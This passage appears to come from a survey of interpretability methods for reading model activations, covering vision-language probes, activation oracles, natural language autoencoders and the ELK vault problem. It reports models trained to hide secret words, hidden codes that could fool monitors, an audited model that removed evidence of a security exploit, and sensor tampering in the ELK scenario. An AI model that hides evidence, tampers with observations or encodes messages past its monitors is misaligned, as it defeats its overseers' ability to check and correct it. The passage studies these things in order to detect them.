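Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks. In some tasks, the goal is to find which of four marked points in one picture matches the marked point in another. For the direct readout, they picked the point whose encoder activation was most similar to that of the original point. They also asked the full model the question, once with the pictures and once with a blank image. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2.

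| Task | Direct readout | Model's answer | Answer with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Find the nearer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

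On several tasks, the model did no better with the pictures than without them. The decoder's layers still held most of the visual information, so it had not been lost before reaching them. Fu and colleagues then trained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, adjusting the same number of parameters in each. Training the language model helped most, which suggests that it was the main bottleneck.

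The comparison somewhat favours the direct readout because it received the positions of the points, whereas the vision-language model had to find the labels in the pictures. For the depth task, Fu and colleagues also trained an extra network on the encoder. They used systems built on Vicuna 1.5, a language model from 2023, but found the same drop in three more widely used models.

The gap persists in *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), where linear probes on visual tokens explained 98.8% of the variation in a textured surface's apparent slant, but the models answered questions about slant poorly. The decoder is not always the weak part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues examined whether a strong language model makes up for weak visual features. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information for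 outlining objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the decoder's layers and then drops steeply.

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to a lack of names. They asked models to match shapes across two pictures. For random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly 29.0% of the time, while comparing its activations at the marked places gave the right answer 74.2% of the time. For familiar shapes such as stars, the model reached 97.3% when it could write out its reasoning, because it could name the shape and look for the same name. For squiggles, written reasoning made some models worse; Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because it invented descriptions that misled it. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles narrowed the gap. If this explanation is right, a model's descriptions are least informative about features that have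 no name.

### What a probe's success proves

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, argues that some of these comparisons measure the wrong thing. The two squiggles to be matched are exact copies, so their activations are already nearly identical at the encoder's output. A readout that receives their positions can match them even if the model hasn't compared them.

Zhang therefore trained a probe on the activation at the position where the model produces its answer. For squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were correct 41% of the time, compared with 64% for this probe and 100% for the readout with known positions. The gap between the answers and the probe remained after correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters. It was also about the same for shapes with familiar names, which counts against Shahgir and colleagues' explanation, at least for this model and task.

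So the model had compared the shapes, and the result was present where it produced its answer. But when Zhang removed the part of the activation that the probe relied on, or made it two or four times as strong, the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Random edits of the same size had similar effects. The probe had found correct information that the model was not using, at least not in that form.

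Matching parts of different objects, such as two animals' legs, failed at an earlier point. On this task, the probe did no better than the model's answers, while a readout from the visual tokens was 16.3 points more accurate than the probe. The information was in the tokens but did not reach the place where the model answers. Zhang then trained only the attention components that compare the two pictures, which number 16 to 32 depending on the model. This raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points, so the models could learn to use the information with very small changes.

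When a linear probe succeeds, the activation contains information that a weighted sum can use to predict the label for pictures like those in the test. The model may not use this information, and the probe may have found a different feature from the one its label names. A probe for "wolf" could have succeeded on the wolf classifier's training pictures by detecting snow. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

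Control tests can rule out some errors. A probe that does equally well with blank images can't be using the picture, and one that learns randomly shuffled labels equally well may just have enough capacity to fit anything.

### The question can change what is there to read

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) shows that a question can change the visual tokens, which this section has so far treated as fixed. In the decoders studied, each token can take in information only from earlier ones, so the question must come before the picture to change the picture's representation as it passes through the layers.

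Song and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B pictures of a few coloured shapes and asked, for example, how many were green. In the middle and later layers, a linear probe could detect from an object's tokens whether the question was about that object. It could not do so when the text only described the shapes or when there was no text. They then isolated the difference between the tokens of relevant and irrelevant objects and added it to the tokens of a blue cross. The model now counted two green shapes instead of one. Such edits worked about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. They also worked on photographs, although the added difference came from the simple shapes.

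The wording also affected how strongly the tokens encoded different attributes. An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the encoding of each object's shape and had little effect on its colour, and an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. When Song and colleagues froze an object's tokens partway through the decoder, the model's confidence in the right answer fell. This suggests that the strengthening helps the model answer, but freezing also stops any other processing of those tokens, which could also explain the drop.

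EmbedLens and DaP can avoid this problem by taking the tokens before they enter the decoder, though DaP's matrix still depends on its question. iLens is more prone to it because it can read any layer. If someone asks about colour before showing the picture and then finds "yellow" in a late layer, the word may be prominent partly because of the question.

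## Turning an internal state into a paragraph and back again

iLens and DaP can return "yellow" and "taxi", but not a statement such as "the yellow taxi is waiting for a passenger". Other translators take an activation as input and write free text about it, from a one-word answer to several paragraphs.

Researchers built these translators for language models that process text, and there seems to be no published version for pictures. The closest work is *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), which studies the attention components that vision-language models use to read printed words in pictures. The same components can extract words, though not sentences, from ordinary image tokens, even before the language model's first layer. Editing the part of the tokens that these components use made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem".

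A free-text translator for pictures should be possible in principle, because image tokens pass through the same layers of the language model as words. In the studies below, the model was processing text rather than a picture, so that text takes the place of the scene.

### Asking questions about an activation

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They trained a language model to do this using cases where they knew the answer. For example, researchers can instruct one model to act like a pirate, record its activations, and train another to answer questions about the first model's tone.

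Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to produce general-purpose translators. The prompt for an Activation Oracle contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h → h + |h| · v / |v|.

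This gives the added activation the same length as h, so one oracle can handle activations of very different sizes. The training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activation. The last task needs no human labels, because any text supplies the answers.

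Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The word did not appear in the text the models were processing. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models, but it still failed in most cases.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucinations and vague answers among the main problems with activation oracles. They changed the training conversations, the number of layers and the formula for adding activations, but the oracles' abilities improved only marginally. Investigators also have to suspect something before they can ask an oracle about it, because the question sets the topic.

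### Training a verbalizer and a reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the two parts of a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, from copies of the model they want to study. The autoencoder needs no questions or known answers.

The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with one empty slot. The program puts the activation into this slot, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, about two-thirds of the way through in the Claude models. It processes the paragraphs, and a learned formula converts its final activation into an estimate of the original.

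Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text, each cut off at a random point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

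After that, no one supplies any descriptions, and the two parts train together. Let h be the original activation, z a description, and r(z) the reconstruction, with h and r(z) both scaled to length 1. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of |h − r(z)|².

Because both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The squared distance is 0 if they point in the same direction, 2 if they are perpendicular and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

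The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with small adjustments that bring r(z) closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description's reward is the negative squared distance between r(z) and h. Suppose four descriptions have squared distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last two less likely.

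The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − r(z)|²) / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning m gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training.

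The text is readable because of the warm start and a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned during the warm start. The loss itself does not require the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's content.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks for which they knew what an activation should encode. The results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests show that information survives the translation but don't show that the translation is the best way to get it.

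Two later studies used activations unlike those in training. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Depending on the model, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, here "queen", and hardly any mentioned the subtracted word. The results were nearly as good for analogies in which the last added word alone never led to the expected word, so simple association can't explain them.

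*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that hint at secret words, like those in the test of Activation Oracles. The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, before those models learned to keep a secret, but their descriptions still contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions in the text.

A high FVE could also come from a hidden code, such as an order of bullet points that stands for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only a little each time. This is good evidence against codes in the wording. But a paraphrase of a false claim is still false, so these tests can't detect a code that uses false statements as signals, like the one *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found in its artificial setting.

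### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions included "rabbit" as a possible ending.

In one description, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into activations, and they took the difference,

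Δ = r(edited text) − r(original text).

They then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, at a strength α:

h → h + α |h| · Δ / |Δ|.

This worked about half the time. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", though some results were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The user asked for an odd number, but the model nearly always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and adding the resulting direction produced odd answers more often than adding a random one did. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the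 reward.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading of the experiment, and their objection seems right. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the experiment shows that some state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

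The edits also don't show that the original descriptions were correct. Adding a "mouse" direction might produce a mouse even if the activation had never encoded a rabbit. The rhyme description has separate support, because earlier researchers used a different method and found planned rhymes at the same line break in Claude Haiku 3.5.

### True themes and false details

Researchers call false or unsupported details in these descriptions confabulations. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

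Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises people to look for themes and to check important findings by other methods. Repetition is limited evidence, though, because neighbouring activations have much in common and could lead to the same mistake.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. Because this difference held only on average, the method can't reliably tell true claims from false ones in a single description. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the deletion result suggested that training for better reconstruction would gradually remove them.

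In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness and truth separately. One language model answered questions about the source text using only the description, and another checked each claim in the description against the source. The second column below includes both claims that the source contradicted and claims it did not mention. The last column shows how often the first model picked the text's true continuation from ten options.

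| Released autoencoder for | Unsupported claims | Correct answers about the source | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can be useful even when some of its details are false. In one example, the source text explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it gave were wrong: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", two of which end in "-ell" like the real one.

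Picking the right continuation may take little more than the topic, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test. They paired similar sources that called for different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If p is the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer, the score is

log [p(with the right description) / p(with the other source's description)].

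A description that mentions only a loan would score 0. If p is 0.8 with the right description and 0.2 with the wrong one, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. During training on three open models, average scores rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Most of the rise came from the wrong description becoming more misleading, though the right one also improved the judge's answers by a much smaller amount.

In the same runs, false claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and an index of these two problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, another open model. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures should be read with caution, but they do show that better reconstruction is not a sign of more accurate text.

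### Information that squared error ignores

Lek and colleagues found that a description can narrow down the possible activations and get no reward for doing so. This gap in the reward is unrelated to false claims.

In their example, an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to be right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). Suppose the reconstructor gets no description and always guesses "right". Its squared error is 0 if the activation is "right", 4 if it is "left", and 2 if it is "up" or "down", so the average is 2. No other guess of length 1 has a lower average error.

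Suppose the description is "horizontal", which leaves only right and left. Guessing "right" gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. Guessing "up" gives an error of 2 in both cases. The description rules out half of the possibilities but doesn't improve the reward.

The cause is that the best possible error depends only on μ, the average of the activations that remain possible:

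smallest average error = 2 − 2|μ|.

For "horizontal", the two activations cancel out, so μ is (0, 0). A description such as "right or up" also rules out half of the possibilities, but its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the error falls from 2 to about 0.59. The verbalizer therefore gets a reward for "right or up" but not for "horizontal", although both descriptions contain the same amount of information.

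Flow-NLA, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The copy is

x = a h + b ε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Suppose that the true activation is "right", that b is 0.6 times a, and that the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is about as close to "up" as to "right". Working out the probabilities gives the following.

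| | Right | Up | Left | Down | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 51% | 44% | 2% | 3% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

The noisy copy makes "left" unlikely and the description excludes "up", so together they nearly settle the answer.

The amount of noise matters. With almost none, the copy reveals the activation and the description adds nothing. With nothing but noise, the reconstructor has only the description, and the original problem returns. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. If ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, the reward is

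R = −½ ∫ (average of |ε − ε̂|²) dλ,

where λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, almost pure noise, to 8, almost pure signal. In the example, "horizontal" earns about log 2 more than an uninformative description. That is exactly the information gained by reducing four equal possibilities to two.

Lek and colleagues trained three open models with the old and the new reward.

| | Unsupported claims, old reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, old reward | Correct answers, Flow-NLA |
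|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for these questions and contained fewer false claims and fewer badly written passages. Flow-NLA did slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus, and slightly better for Gemma, at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

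But most claims were still unsupported, and the example with four directions doesn't fully explain the improvement. It shows why a true statement can fail to increase the old reward, but not why a false one would increase it. "Gellell" might earn a reward because it leads the reconstructor to an activation similar to the one for "Grizzell". Flow-NLA could reward the same mistake, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claims.

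### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much the result depends on the summaries used for the warm start. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's ordinary guesses about what the model was processing and another on guesses Claude had deliberately made false. A judge model then rated how plausible the claims were, giving partial credit.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
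|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left a roughly tenfold gap in plausibility. It also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims less plausible than they were after the warm start.

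One explanation Zhang and Turner suggest is that a few true statements may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when asked to invent everything, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word matters most. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn which ones go with which texts.

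Training removed some unwanted content. In another run, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence repeated for every activation wastes space. Remarks about Carthage woven into the summaries also nearly disappeared. Training evidently removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, and a false claim can stay if it does help.

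### Why a good reconstruction does not make each sentence true

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with another, so that no two texts get the same replacement. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it first. The new round trip is

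(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

which is the old round trip, so every reconstruction score stays the same.

For instance, σ could swap "red light" and "green light". The verbalizer would write "green light" where it previously wrote "red light", and vice versa, and the reconstructor would swap the words back. The reconstructed activations would be just as accurate, but anyone reading the text would mistake red lights for green ones and green lights for red ones. Even a perfect round-trip score can't rule this out.

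The proof doesn't show that training leads to such swaps. The warm start and the penalty on unusual wording both favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï allows that reconstruction and truth may be correlated in practice. But any assurance about what the words mean comes from the warm start and the penalty.

Šekrst and Geld make a related distinction between identifying a state and describing it, much as a shelf mark can locate a library book without indicating what it is about. The reward also applies to the whole description, so an accurate paragraph can earn it even if the sentence next to it contributes nothing.

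Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from released autoencoders. A language model wrote short, true accounts of conversations, then changed one or two claims in each to produce up to eight false versions. If a user had asked about trademark compliance, a false version might mention copyright instead. A judge model had to pick the true account using only the description of one activation from near the end of the conversation.

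The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half. Since an account can stand out even without evidence, Denamganaï also gave the judge the description of a different conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right description therefore closed

(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 12%

of the gap to a perfect score. The figure was about 26% for Gemma-3-12B. With the full transcript, it was nearly 100%.

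The descriptions were much better for telling whole conversations apart. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 for Qwen. This fits the finding that themes are more reliable than details. The verbalizer may not be the only cause of the low score for details, because a linear probe on the activation did little better. One activation may not contain many of these details in an easily accessible form.

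Denamganaï also looked for private codes by replacing the judge with either the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer or one from a different autoencoder. The choice of reconstructor made no significant difference for Qwen's descriptions. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one when the true account kept its original wording, but worse when the account was paraphrased. Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor may share some private conventions, but these can't explain why both autoencoders did badly on details.

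### Testing claims about the model itself

It is harder to check whether a misleading hint caused a model's answer than whether a conversation mentions trademarks, because the transcript can look the same either way. Denamganaï determined this by also asking Qwen2.5-7B the same multiple-choice questions without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect in the activation, but the text descriptions never mentioned the hint. Judges who relied on those descriptions closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score.

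Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the description of the model's activations whether the mark was the cause. The judge's performance improved early in training but not after the first 100 steps, and changes to the method didn't help much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Denamganaï's probe makes that less likely, at least for the task and model in that study.

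With longer training, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model was solving a math problem and when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. This may be because the descriptions have limited space, so facts that matter to an investigator are replaced by facts that help the reconstructor more. In the extreme case, a verbalizer could make reconstruction accurate by repeating the source text word for word.

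Bazzani and Mossing obtained better results on most of their tests by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. They also tried averaging activations over longer passages, which reduces the computation needed to describe a long transcript. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because the evidence for them was concentrated in a few places, but it made invented facts easier to detect as long as the averaged passage was no longer than the fabricated one.

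To reduce confabulation, the researchers added 50 training steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in detecting concepts that they had added to the activations. When they used this reward throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged, much as an image captioner can avoid hallucinations by leaving things out.

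This reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text. In an audit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had removed evidence of a security exploit, and the descriptions called this an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript can confirm the removal but not the motive. Training a verbalizer to be right about the text might also make it more accurate about motives, but the judge's scores can't show whether it does.

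## Whether the words come from the system or from its translator

A language model used as a translator has already learned a lot about the world. If it outputs "snow" for an activation from the wolf classifier, the word may come from what the classifier encoded or from the translator's learned association between huskies and snow. To tell these apart, researchers first have to decide what would count as a correct translation, since the classifier doesn't encode anything in words.

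### A dictionary for messages made of numbers

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied networks that really do send messages. They trained pairs of small networks, called agents, to play cooperative games in which each agent sends the other a list of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must reach their goals without colliding. The agents learned what to send using only the games' rewards. Nobody speaks both this "neuralese" and English, so there are no translated texts from which to learn a translation.

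One could translate each message as whatever people say most often in the same situation, but people often say uninformative things. Andreas and colleagues compare beliefs instead. A phrase is a good translation of a message if both lead a listener to similar beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let x be the speaker's situation, y what the listener observes, and z a message. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief is

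β(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x, y) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, y),

where the sum runs over all possible situations x′. The mismatch between a message z and a phrase z′ is

q(z, z′) = average of Σ β(x | z, y) log [β(x | z, y) / β(x | z′, y)].

The sum is the KL divergence, which Kim and colleagues used to compare attention maps. The average is over cases where the message and the phrase are likely to occur. A mismatch of 0 means identical beliefs, and the best translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

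Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car is equally likely to be entering the intersection, waiting, or already across. An agent sends a certain message 80% of the time when the car is entering, 20% of the time when it is waiting, and never when it is across. People say "ok" half the time in all three situations. They say "crossing now" 9% of the time when the car is entering, 1% of the time when it is waiting, and never when it is across.

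| | Belief: entering | Belief: waiting | Belief: across | Mismatch with the message | How often people say it when the agent sends the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | 80% | 20% | 0% | | |
| "ok" | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 50% |
| "crossing now" | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.04 | 7% |

Choosing the most frequent phrase gives "ok", while matching beliefs gives "crossing now".

A translation can also help the listener act correctly without being accurate. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the speaker's language has separate words for a large hexagon, a small octagon and a large triangle, while the listener's language has only "many" and "few" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull the lever that matches the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener a more accurate belief, but the listener can't tell whether the shape is the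 large hexagon or the small octagon. Translating it as "few" makes the listener think of the triangle, which is also large, and pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues prefer "many" because they want people to form true beliefs about the agents.

They prove that this choice limits the reward lost in translation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, listeners act optimally on their beliefs, and no mismatch exceeds D, translation lowers the average reward by at most √(2D). This bound is loose, since it would allow a loss of about 0.3 even if every translation were as close as "crossing now".

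In two games about identifying a colour or a picture of a bird, matching beliefs worked better than choosing the most frequent phrase or a random one. The driving game was harder. The table shows how often a listener picked the speaker's actual situation out of two. The English listener is a model fitted to human data, and it agreed with real people 77% of the time on this task.

| Translation method | Agent's messages, English listener | People's messages, agent as listener |
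|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 50% | 50% |
| Most frequent phrase | 45% | 45% |
| Matching beliefs | 57% | 61% |
| None (shared language) | 77% | 85% |

When an agent drove alongside a recording of a human player, the average reward was slightly higher with matching beliefs (1.54) than with the most frequent phrase (1.49). The completion rate was 67% with both methods. Two agents using their own language earned 1.93.

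The criterion can be applied to pictures by replacing the message with the activation and the speaker's situation with the scene. "Snow" is then a good translation to the extent that the activation occurs for the scenes people would call snowy. For the wolf classifier, "pale ground" would probably match better, provided the test pictures included sand and concrete. But the criterion covers only which scenes go with an activation, not what the classifier does with it. It also requires knowing what each scene was, which was easy in these games because the program recorded every position.

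### When nobody can check the answer

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered a case in which people cannot find out what happened. An AI system controls the sensors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a video and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose the plan whose predicted video looks best, but some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor would presumably have to encode the tampering.

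Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter" that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has encoded into human concepts. The *human simulator* extracts only the video and the actions from the predictor's state and computes what a person would conclude from them.

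| What happens | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly carries it off | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | None, because people cannot tell | No | Yes |

In symbols, let s be the predictor's state, T(s) the direct translator's answer, v(s) the video and actions, and H(v(s)) the answer a person would give after seeing them. The training data contain only cases in which

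T(s) = H(v(s)).

The two reporters therefore give identical answers in training, so no way of scoring those answers can distinguish between them, even with more examples of the same kind. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

One proposed reply is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then supply the correct labels. That would rule out a reporter that simulates a casual observer, but not one that simulates a person who checks for every trick a human could think of. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but perhaps more slowly than the predictor learns it.

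Other proposed solutions are meant to favour the direct translator based on how it works. The table lists several from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which summarizes 197 contest entries.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations | Honest answers contain useful information | The answers can carry a code, for instance in their phrasing |
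| Penalize abrupt changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes little | A human simulator's answer flips as soon as a trick becomes too fast for the camera | A tiny change in the state, like adding "not" to a sentence, can mean a large change in the world |
| Penalize using many activations | A human simulator needs the whole video | What a person would believe may take fewer activations to work out than the truth |
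| Start with a simple predictor and update the reporter as the predictor improves | Small updates may preserve honesty | The predictor may develop an entirely new way of predicting |

The first proposal closely resembles the round trip of a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrases provide evidence against codes in the phrasing, but a reporter could also encode information in answers that nobody can check. The Alignment Research Center's example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

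Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that good answers on checkable cases cannot rule out a human simulator, but not that real networks tend to learn one.

The problem is more immediate when a translator for pictures learns from human captions. For the husky on sand, a direct translator attached to the wolf classifier might output "snow", while the human caption would mention sand. In the vault example, the two reporters at least score equally well in training, but here training would penalize the direct translator for reporting the classifier's mistake and reward a translator that recovered the picture and described it as a person would.

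### Comparing a verbalizer with a reader of the input

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing verbalizers reveal anything that people could not learn without them. They call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

They tested two methods on models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes reads a single activation. LIT, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's questions, receives the activations for a whole text. The task was to complete facts, such as the currency of the United States. For comparison, they gave the same model the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.

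| Fact | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For Ministral, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. Patchscopes did badly even though it produced many outputs per question and got credit if any of them contained the answer.

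Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the input to explain LIT's results. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activations it produced, a procedure called inversion. An ordinary Llama 3 answered the questions from the reconstructed text and also averaged 0.64. So a verbalizer could do well on this test by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

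### Giving the two models different facts

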